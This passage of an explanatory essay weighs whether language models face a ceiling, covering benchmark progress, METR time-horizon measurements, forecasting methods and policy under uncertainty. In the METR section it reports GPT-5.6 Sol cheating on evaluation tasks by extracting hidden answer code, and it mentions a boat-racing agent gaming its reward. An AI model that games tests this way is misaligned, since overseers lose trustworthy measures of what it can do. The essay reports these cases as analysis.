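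Mitchell argues that language models have similar weaknesses, and that high benchmark scores hide them. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school mathematics problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included such details. Those models are now about two years old, so the result is better evidence of a weakness in their training than of a permanent limit.

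More recent models have made mistakes that are just as odd. In February 2026 people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World reports that 42 of 53 models said to walk, even though the car has to be there. Yubo Li and colleagues then studied six openly available models and found that the short distance influenced the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car.

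Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who declared the age of scaling over, considers this kind of failure fundamental. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Sutskever expects a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, to have the better career.

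Driving shows how large the difference can be. Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised practice, which comes to about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system, which is not a language model, has driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer, or over 130,000 times as far. (A teenager has also spent years learning to see and move before getting into the driver's seat.)

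A model that generalises poorly may still become excellent at a task if developers can generate millions of practice problems, as they can in programming. Poor generalisation is a more serious limit where examples are scarce, as in a rare emergency or a new field of science.

It is also hard to tell whether models are getting better at generalising. Developers often fix a famous failure by training on similar questions, so a model that answers the car-wash question correctly a year later may not generalise any better. Researchers could write new trick questions for each generation of models and keep them secret. If new models failed these as often as older models did, while doing well on the published questions, that would be strong evidence for Mitchell and Sutskever's view.

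### The case for world models

LeCun now makes a broader case against relying on language models. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses his alternative, which centres on world models. A world model predicts what will happen next, given the current state of the world and a possible action. Someone about to move a sofa uses one to imagine turning it on its side. A machine with a good world model could search for a series of actions that reaches its goal, even in a new situation.

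LeCun says a "pure" language model doesn't search, because it only writes one token after another. Some systems produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. He considers this a primitive kind of search and doesn't count those systems as pure language models. He thinks the search should use abstract representations instead of words.

LeCun thinks language models are hard to extend to the physical world because video is much less predictable than text. A model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. His proposed design, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), converts its input into a simpler description and predicts how that description will change. He compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.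 The main difficulty is "collapse", in which the network gives every scene the same description, so its predictions are always right but useless.

Some evidence supports the design. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, one of Meta's versions, moved objects it had not seen before. But success with a robot arm doesn't rule out that language models could learn about the world in another way.

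The evidence on that question is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The model developed an internal representation of the board and used it to choose moves. Another group trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions through New York City. The models predicted turns almost perfectly, but the map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets, which a traveller might not notice until a closed road forced a detour.

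LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained only on language would never approach human intelligence, however long the training lasted. That year LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text-trained model would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Later chatbots answered such questions easily, which refuted his example, but describing what happens to a cup on a table is easier than carrying the table without spilling anything. The broader claim is also hard to test on today's leading models, because their developers train them on images and on tasks with rewards as well as on text.

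### What the Stanford panel concluded

The 12-member panel behind Stanford's AI100 report, chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, described limits on resources. As Constantin explains, new, high-quality data is scarce and the compute for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel did not conclude that the method itself has a ceiling, though news coverage of the report in November 2026 could give that impression.

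The panel expects better algorithms and smaller models along with the shift to reasoning. Smith's list of takeaways includes no claim that language models can't go beyond a certain level. The report also has a warning that it will be out of date by the time people read it.

### Tests that were meant to be hard

Critics have often pointed to particular tests as evidence that language models lack something essential. Some of the best known have fallen quickly.

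| Test | Released | Best score around release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 10% | 77% (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% (September 2026) |

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of Chollet's visual puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77%.

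ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve every game, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best AI result in the foundation's paper on the test. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

The September result depends on the harness. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% from the same day, using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 62.7% comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. Part of the higher score is due to the software around the model, so a headline that credited it to the model alone would overstate what the model did. The higher score may still be the relevant one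 for someone asking what the whole system can do.

The early and late scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 research-level mathematics problems and published a corrected version with 43 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can't explain much of the rise in scores. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and every early correct answer was to a sound one, the early score on sound problems would still be only about 9%. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores.

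According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated. Anyone who took the early scores on these tests as a limit of the method would have been wrong within 14 months.

These results don't show that the same progress has happened in ordinary work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, agents now succeed 96% of the time, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). But maintainers of such software who reviewed AI fixes for METR would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the test. The two figures may come from different models, so we can't combine them into a single success rate. A fix can pass every automatic test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

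Research tasks show a similar gap. In AI Index results reported by R&D World, the best group of agents scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a test with questions that require working with scientific papers. Experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. The best systems also scored below 20% at replicating astrophysics papers, even though leading models beat human chemists on average in a test of chemistry questions. Newer models may have narrowed these gaps, but nobody could have predicted their size from the chemistry scores.

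### Why neither a proof nor a trend settles the question

A mathematical proof applies only to a system that meets its assumptions. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are never corrected, and Sikka and Sikka's result holds most clearly for a model that answers in one pass. Developers got around both assumptions by adding reasoning and tools. A proof that allowed for every possible tool would have to cover everything a computer can do, so it would limit other kinds of AI just as much.

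The record of broken barriers has a different weakness. People who design these tests choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start low and can rise a lot. Developers then work hard on the tests that attract attention. An ability that nobody has turned into a popular test could remain poor for years without counting against the record. And once a model scores close to 100%, the test can't show whether its successors are better.

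The best evidence for a ceiling would be scores that stayed flat over several generations of models on a task that most adults find easy, tested with secret questions. The scores would have to stay flat even after developers had tried different training data, more reasoning and better harnesses. This would be much stronger evidence than a low score on a new test, but it would still apply only to the methods tried so far.

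### Would another kind of AI have the same ceiling?

LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. He thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that scaling language models won't supply them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is less certain that breakthroughs are needed. Transformer quotes him as giving roughly even odds that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

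Investors are already funding alternatives. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning, raised a similar sum for a company that wants to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of human data. His best-known example of this approach is AlphaZero, which beat the strongest chess programs without training on any human games. Other companies combine language models with explicit logical rules.

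None of these approaches has yet produced a general system that rivals the leading language models. Oliver Cameron, who runs a company that builds world models, compares today's versions to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. World models also need video of everyday activities, which is harder to collect than text, so some companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. LeCun himself says a new idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did.

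A ceiling for language models might therefore delay more capable AI by a few months or by decades. The delay would probably be shorter if a new method could build on existing models. Those models might also help researchers find the new method.

A successor might also be harder to control. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models learn an approximation of human values from their training text, which gives developers a starting point. A system that learned only from rewards would not have one. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program trained to score points in a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles because that earned more points than finishing the race.

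## How do forecasters work without a theory, and how well have they done?

Forecasters have no theory that lets them calculate what a future model will do, so they extend trends, combine test scores, collect opinions or write detailed stories about the coming years. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing theory.

The simplest method is to measure something repeatedly and extend the trend line. This works as long as whatever drove the past growth continues, but forecasters can't tell from the line when that will stop.

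Single benchmarks make poor trends because models soon answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known scores:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The method can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models took both. But it assumes one number can summarise a model's abilities, which is doubtful for a system that beats experts at science but can't read a clock.

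Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model would reach 166 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, so the forecast was good, but nobody could have used it to predict what a model with that score could do.

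Other forecasters collect people's predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI specialists and "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting competitions. It has to assume that they know things they can't put into a formula, and that their mistakes partly cancel out. Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone predict the answer to a precisely worded question and combines the predictions. It scores people when a question is settled, which encourages accuracy, but a question about general AI might take decades to settle.

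Some forecasters write detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might take over AI research and then quickly surpass people. The detail lets readers check how each development is supposed to lead to the next, but every added step makes the whole scenario less likely.

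### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely cited trend is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced.

 

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Agents then attempt each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

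P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which P is 50%. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The agent would have a 75% chance of completing a task that takes a human two hours, and at least an 80% chance only on tasks of about 71 minutes or less.

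A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. It doesn't mean that an agent could replace an employee for a day and a half, because the human testers had no previous knowledge of the projects. METR therefore compares them to new hires or freelancers. The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

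### How fast is the horizon growing?

In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
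| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old set of tasks and 55% longer on the new one, although the model hadn't changed.

In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent horizons by up to a quarter. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is almost exactly 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, and reaching it would take log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings. The date depends on which part of the record a forecaster extends:

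| Period fitted | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 167 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 16 months | June 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 25 months | February 2028 |

These doubling times are from January. The correction changed them only slightly, to 129 days for the period since 2023 according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and about 188 days for the whole series according to Poleg.

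An error in the starting point matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon were 6 hours instead of 12, the date would be one doubling later, or three to six and a half months. Requiring higher reliability would delay it more. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour, so reaching an 80% chance of completing a month-long task would take about seven doublings, or roughly 21 months at the fast rate and 46 at the slow one.

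Both rates are defensible. The fast one describes the period in which developers began training reasoning models, while the slow one uses more data and gives less weight to what may have been a temporary boost. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many models from 2024 had horizons in the easier range, which may have made growth since then look faster than it was.

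### Why are the longest horizons unreliable?

METR's set has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR timed humans on five of them. It estimated the times for the others, and such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The longest estimates are also likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to rank among the longest.

METR's (2026) review of the modelling shows how much this matters for Opus 4.6. Without the public tasks, the model's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7. When the reviewer changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours rather than rising, because a few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors had already warned that many people overstate the precision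 of the measurements.

By May, METR considered any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

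| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. METR considered none of the three values robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmarks and partly on the long-term trend. That was reasonable, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement is not independent evidence for the trend.

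METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

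### How have past forecasts turned out?

Many forecasters have underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. The superforecasters' Brier score on this question (the squared error, so lower is better) was 0.95, and the specialists' was 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One event is weak evidence, but both groups also underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. In 2026 the Institute said that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

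In a 2025 conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, looked back at his November 2023 prediction that leading AI companies might have yearly revenues of $30 billion or $100 billion in ten years. By 2025 he expected them to reach that level by about 2028 or 2029. Even that may have been too cautious, since Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion.

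Barnett asked why Erdil, who kept moving his forecast for advanced AI earlier, didn't adopt a much earlier date. The logic is sound, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. Erdil replied that he had made too few revisions to show a bias.

Forecasts don't always move in the same direction, though. Between 2020 and early 2025, the average forecast for general AI on Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five. In the second half of 2025, forecasters began to expect a longer wait (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*). By July 2026 the Metaculus date was October 2032, about two years later than in early 2025, although test scores had risen quickly. The later date and the higher scores are not necessarily inconsistent, because forecasters may have expected even faster progress or decided that the tests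 measured less than they had thought.

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. When its authors graded it, they found that events had moved more slowly than in the scenario. Kokotajlo's median when the scenario came out was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031, though many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction.

How well the *AI 2027* scenario has held up still depends on the measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario or METR's trend would imply. But the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describes a study of Anthropic in which METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they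 did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi considers this several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The two findings cover different companies and measure different things. Naam looks at everyday work, while the Anthropic estimate relies partly on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The estimate also includes models Anthropic has not released. Zvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace has hardly changed, which fits the index's steady rise up to GPT-6 Astra. METR's study is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions.

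### Why are current forecasts decades apart?

Some of the disagreement among forecasts comes from how the questions are worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later.

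Current forecasts use even more varied definitions:

| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
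| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

A delay in robotics could push back the second Metaculus date without affecting Kokotajlo's. The Institute's median date would be even later without its condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%.

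Erdil and Barnett show how much one person's predicted date can depend on the event being forecast. In 2025, Barnett expected AI to have the abilities needed for explosive economic growth in about 10 to 15 years. But he was only 70% to 80% sure that such abilities would make the economy grow by 30% a year, so his median estimate for that growth was 20 years or more.

Erdil's median estimate was that growth would exceed 5% a year in about 35 years, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. They also disagreed about the evidence. Erdil gave more weight to ordinary competence, such as changing a plan when it isn't working, than to mathematics and programming. He pointed out that Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though it had been trained on many guides to the game. New mathematics scores would do little to narrow their disagreement, but a model that could reliably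 run errands on a computer might.

### Does averaging opinions produce knowledge?

Whether Evans was right to dismiss averages of experts' forecasts depends on how the experts' errors are related. If each of n experts is typically wrong by s years, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose each expert's forecast is typically off by 10 years, and we average the forecasts of 100 experts. If their errors are independent, the average is typically off by one year. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.5, the average is typically off by about seven years, and asking another thousand experts would hardly help. People who forecast AI read the same papers and look at the same charts, so they probably share many of their errors.

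We can test some forecasters by checking their calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many settled questions, because chance alone will often put the count anywhere from 65 to 75 out of 100, even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Researchers can collect enough questions about next year's benchmarks, but the arrival of general AI will settle only one question, probably too late to help anyone choose which forecasters to trust.

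A good record on other subjects may not carry over to AI either. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, and they did worse than the AI specialists on the Olympiad question. Evans is therefore right that an average date for AGI isn't knowledge in the way a calculated critical mass is. But his objection is too strong for near-term questions with clear answers, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes. A survey also shows how widely informed people disagree, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure of a particular year.

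### Common mistakes about timelines

Toby Ord described 14 mistakes in an interview with Wiblin (2026), several of which help explain why a rising trend can mislead. People assume that the current benchmark is the last one, although another missing ability has often become obvious once AI systems mastered a test. They extend trends without a clear endpoint, since nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. They expect computing power and other inputs to keep growing at the same rate, and different abilities to arrive together. They are also too easily impressed by a model's surface performance.

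Ord thinks people also misunderstand AI research. They treat it as programming or "hill-climbing" (making small changes and keeping the ones that help), but it may also need new ideas of a kind that AI systems haven't yet shown they can produce. People confuse intelligence with capability too. Ord compares a very intelligent new system to a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company, and he thinks gaining that experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. A related mistake is to forecast what AI could do when the question is what it will do.

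People make the other mistakes when they use forecasts. They remember the central date and forget the range, dismiss experts who disagree, and use the same word for different events. Some treat "we don't know" as a reason to carry on as usual. Others choose the plan they would least regret instead of the one likely to do the most good.

Most of the mistakes about trends and research make advanced AI seem closer than it is, so the list is less useful for explaining failures like the Olympiad forecast. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world and double the pace of science is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years to a century. He still thinks governments pay too little attention to the early dates.

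### How to state a forecast

A forecast is more useful as a distribution than as a single year. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts by then. His 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone who hears only "2028" or "2030" will think he is much more certain than he is.

The forecast also needs a rule for deciding whether it came true. People could argue over whether "AI will do a month of work by 2028" had come true. A better version would be "METR will publish a 50% time horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027." The rule should also state how to count cheating, how many of the long tasks people must have completed under timed conditions, and who decides the outcome if METR stops publishing. GPT-5.6 Sol's test results could have settled this forecast either way, depending on details like these.

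Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster thinks the 89-day and 197-day doubling times are equally likely. Over the next six months, the horizon would grow about 4.1-fold at the fast rate and 1.9-fold at the slow one. Measurements are noisy, so a fourfold increase wouldn't rule out the slow rate. But if that result is four times as likely under the fast rate as under the slow one, the forecaster should raise the probability of the fast rate from 50% to 80%. An increase of about 2.8-fold would fit both rates equally well, so it shouldn't change the forecast much.

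## How should governments decide when experts do not know?

Governments have to make AI policy while experts' forecasts are decades apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

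David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects, but once the effects are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923. By the time governments began to restrict lead in the 1970s, refineries and car engines had been designed around it. The United States did not finish removing it from ordinary petrol until 1996. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

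### Three policies and two futures

Suppose language models will either reach a plateau or rapidly gain dangerous abilities. A government can impose strict rules now, wait, or prepare. Preparing means paying for tests and expert staff, and drafting rules that take effect when a model passes a stated test, called a trigger. The costs in this table are invented, and include both the harm AI does and the benefits lost because of a policy.

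| Policy | Cost if plateau | Cost if rapid gains | Expected cost, 5% chance of rapid gains | Expected cost, 20% chance | Expected cost, 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 30 | 40 | 30.5 | 32 | 37 |
| Wait | 0 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 140 |
| Prepare with triggers | 10 | 60 | 12.5 | 20 | 45 |

Each option's expected cost is the average of its two possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Waiting is cheapest if the chance of rapid gains is below about 7%, preparing is cheapest between 7% and 50%, and strict rules are cheapest above 50%.

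The answer also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If rapid gains would cause an unprepared country a loss of 2,000 instead of 200, waiting has the lowest expected loss only when the chance of rapid gains is below about 0.5%. If strict rules would block benefits worth 100 instead of 30, they never have the lowest expected loss, even if rapid gains are certain.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the cards in the deck. AI risk has no comparable record or model, so forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can be sure of the costs either, or even whether a particular restriction would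 make a catastrophe less likely.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise expected cost. But a government that waits is still betting against rapid gains, even if it never estimates their probability. With the costs in the table, waiting makes sense only if that probability is below 7%. Ministers who can't estimate it may still be able to say whether they think it is that low.

### Precaution

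In the interview *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation, explains the precautionary principle: a government allows a new technology only if its developers can show that it is harmless, or that any harm will stay below a set level. In the table, a government that looks only at the worst outcome would choose strict rules, because their highest cost is 40, compared with 60 for preparing and 200 for waiting.

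Requiring proof of safety in advance makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible. Before testing an atomic bomb, physicists were right to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere. AI developers can't calculate a safety margin as those physicists did, so they couldn't meet a government's demand for proof that a language model could never help anyone do serious harm.

Howell warns that precaution can block benefits and protect people from the wrong danger. Her example is the rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a car. The rule dealt with risks familiar from horses and carriages, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car. (Britain's flag law dates from 1865, about twenty years before the first petrol cars, so it also shows an old rule being applied to a new technology.) Howell adds that strict rules favour large companies, which can afford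 to comply.

In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such restrictions need a stronger justification when they respond to harm that hasn't happened, restrict people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypass the normal lawmaking process. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

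### Robust decisions

A government can also look for a policy that does tolerably well in every future it considers plausible. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method for this called robust decision-making. Analysts test a policy against many simulated futures to find the conditions in which it fails, then revise it to deal with those conditions.

Governments can compare policies by regret, the difference between a policy's cost and the lowest possible cost in the same future. If models reach a plateau, strict rules cost 30 more than waiting. If models gain abilities rapidly, waiting costs 160 more than strict rules. Preparing costs 10 more than the best choice in a plateau and 20 more with rapid gains, so its largest regret, 20, is the smallest of the three.

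This rule is weak because it ignores probability. If rapid gains were 90% likely, strict rules would have an expected loss of 39 and preparing would have an expected loss of 55, but a government minimizing regret would still prepare. This is why Toby Ord considers it a mistake to choose the least regrettable plan. Minimizing regret is more reasonable when the odds are unknown than when a government has good evidence about them.

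### Keeping options open

A fourth approach is to gather information and put off decisions that are hard to reverse. If the chance of rapid gains is 20%, the best policy in the table has an expected cost of 20. If the government knew in advance which future was coming, it would wait if that was a plateau and impose strict rules otherwise, at an average cost of 8. Perfect information would therefore be worth 12, but it would be worth nothing if it arrived too late to act on.

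*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the legal research group LawAI, recommends this approach for AI. The paper assumes, among other things, a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who thinks that very unlikely will see less reason to pay for options that governments may never use.

Governments also lose some options if they wait. A government can still hire experts next year, but it can't recall an "open-weight" model, one whose parameters anyone can download, after people have copied it.

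### How governments use scenarios

Scenarios help officials find out where a policy would fail. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Safety Report compares each one to the history of another technology.

| AI progress | Systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
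| Stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Slows | Useful assistants that learn new skills poorly | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work | DNA sequencing, which improved at an increasing rate |

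The British government has its own set of scenarios. For the first version, officials and more than 70 outside experts chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it. They gave each one two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. After they removed the implausible ones, 13 were left, and the experts voted for the five they found most useful.

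The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates these scenarios. Progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but AI causes little disruption in the first and a lot in the second. Progress continues in two others, one of which has widespread job losses. In the fifth, "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost every mental task.

Officials can use these scenarios to test a plan. Suppose a ministry wants to fund four-year programming degrees for 10,000 students. The plan might work well in "Slow Burn", but in "Transformation Economy", where AI does most tasks without people, many of the jobs could be gone by the time the students graduate. The ministry could reduce the risk by funding shorter courses or teaching skills that are useful in several occupations.

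The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, so officials can see where a plan fails but not how much to spend on preventing the failure. AI also keeps improving in every one of them, so a department that used only the British scenarios would never test its plans against a complete stall, which the OECD set includes.

### Will the warning come in time?

Governments can reasonably wait for evidence only if it will arrive early enough for them to respond. Suppose a law takes 24 months to draft, pass and bring into force. If METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability, doubles every 4 months, as recent estimates suggest, it will grow 64-fold in that time. If it doubles every 7 months, as METR estimated earlier, it will grow about 11-fold. A horizon of 12 hours when drafting began would reach about 770 hours at the faster rate, or about 130 at the slower one, by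 the time the law took effect.

These figures measure task length, and a 64-fold increase in length doesn't mean 64 times the danger. But suppose systems become dangerous at a horizon of 167 hours, a working month, and the government starts drafting its law when the horizon reaches 12 hours. The dangerous level is then 3.8 doublings away, which takes about 15 months at the fast rate and 27 at the slow one. A law that takes two years would arrive about nine months late or three months early.

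The government would have to start at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, a horizon of about 2.6 hours, to be on time at the fast rate. Leading models passed that horizon in 2025. An earlier trigger also means more false alarms, because progress may stop before models reach the dangerous level.

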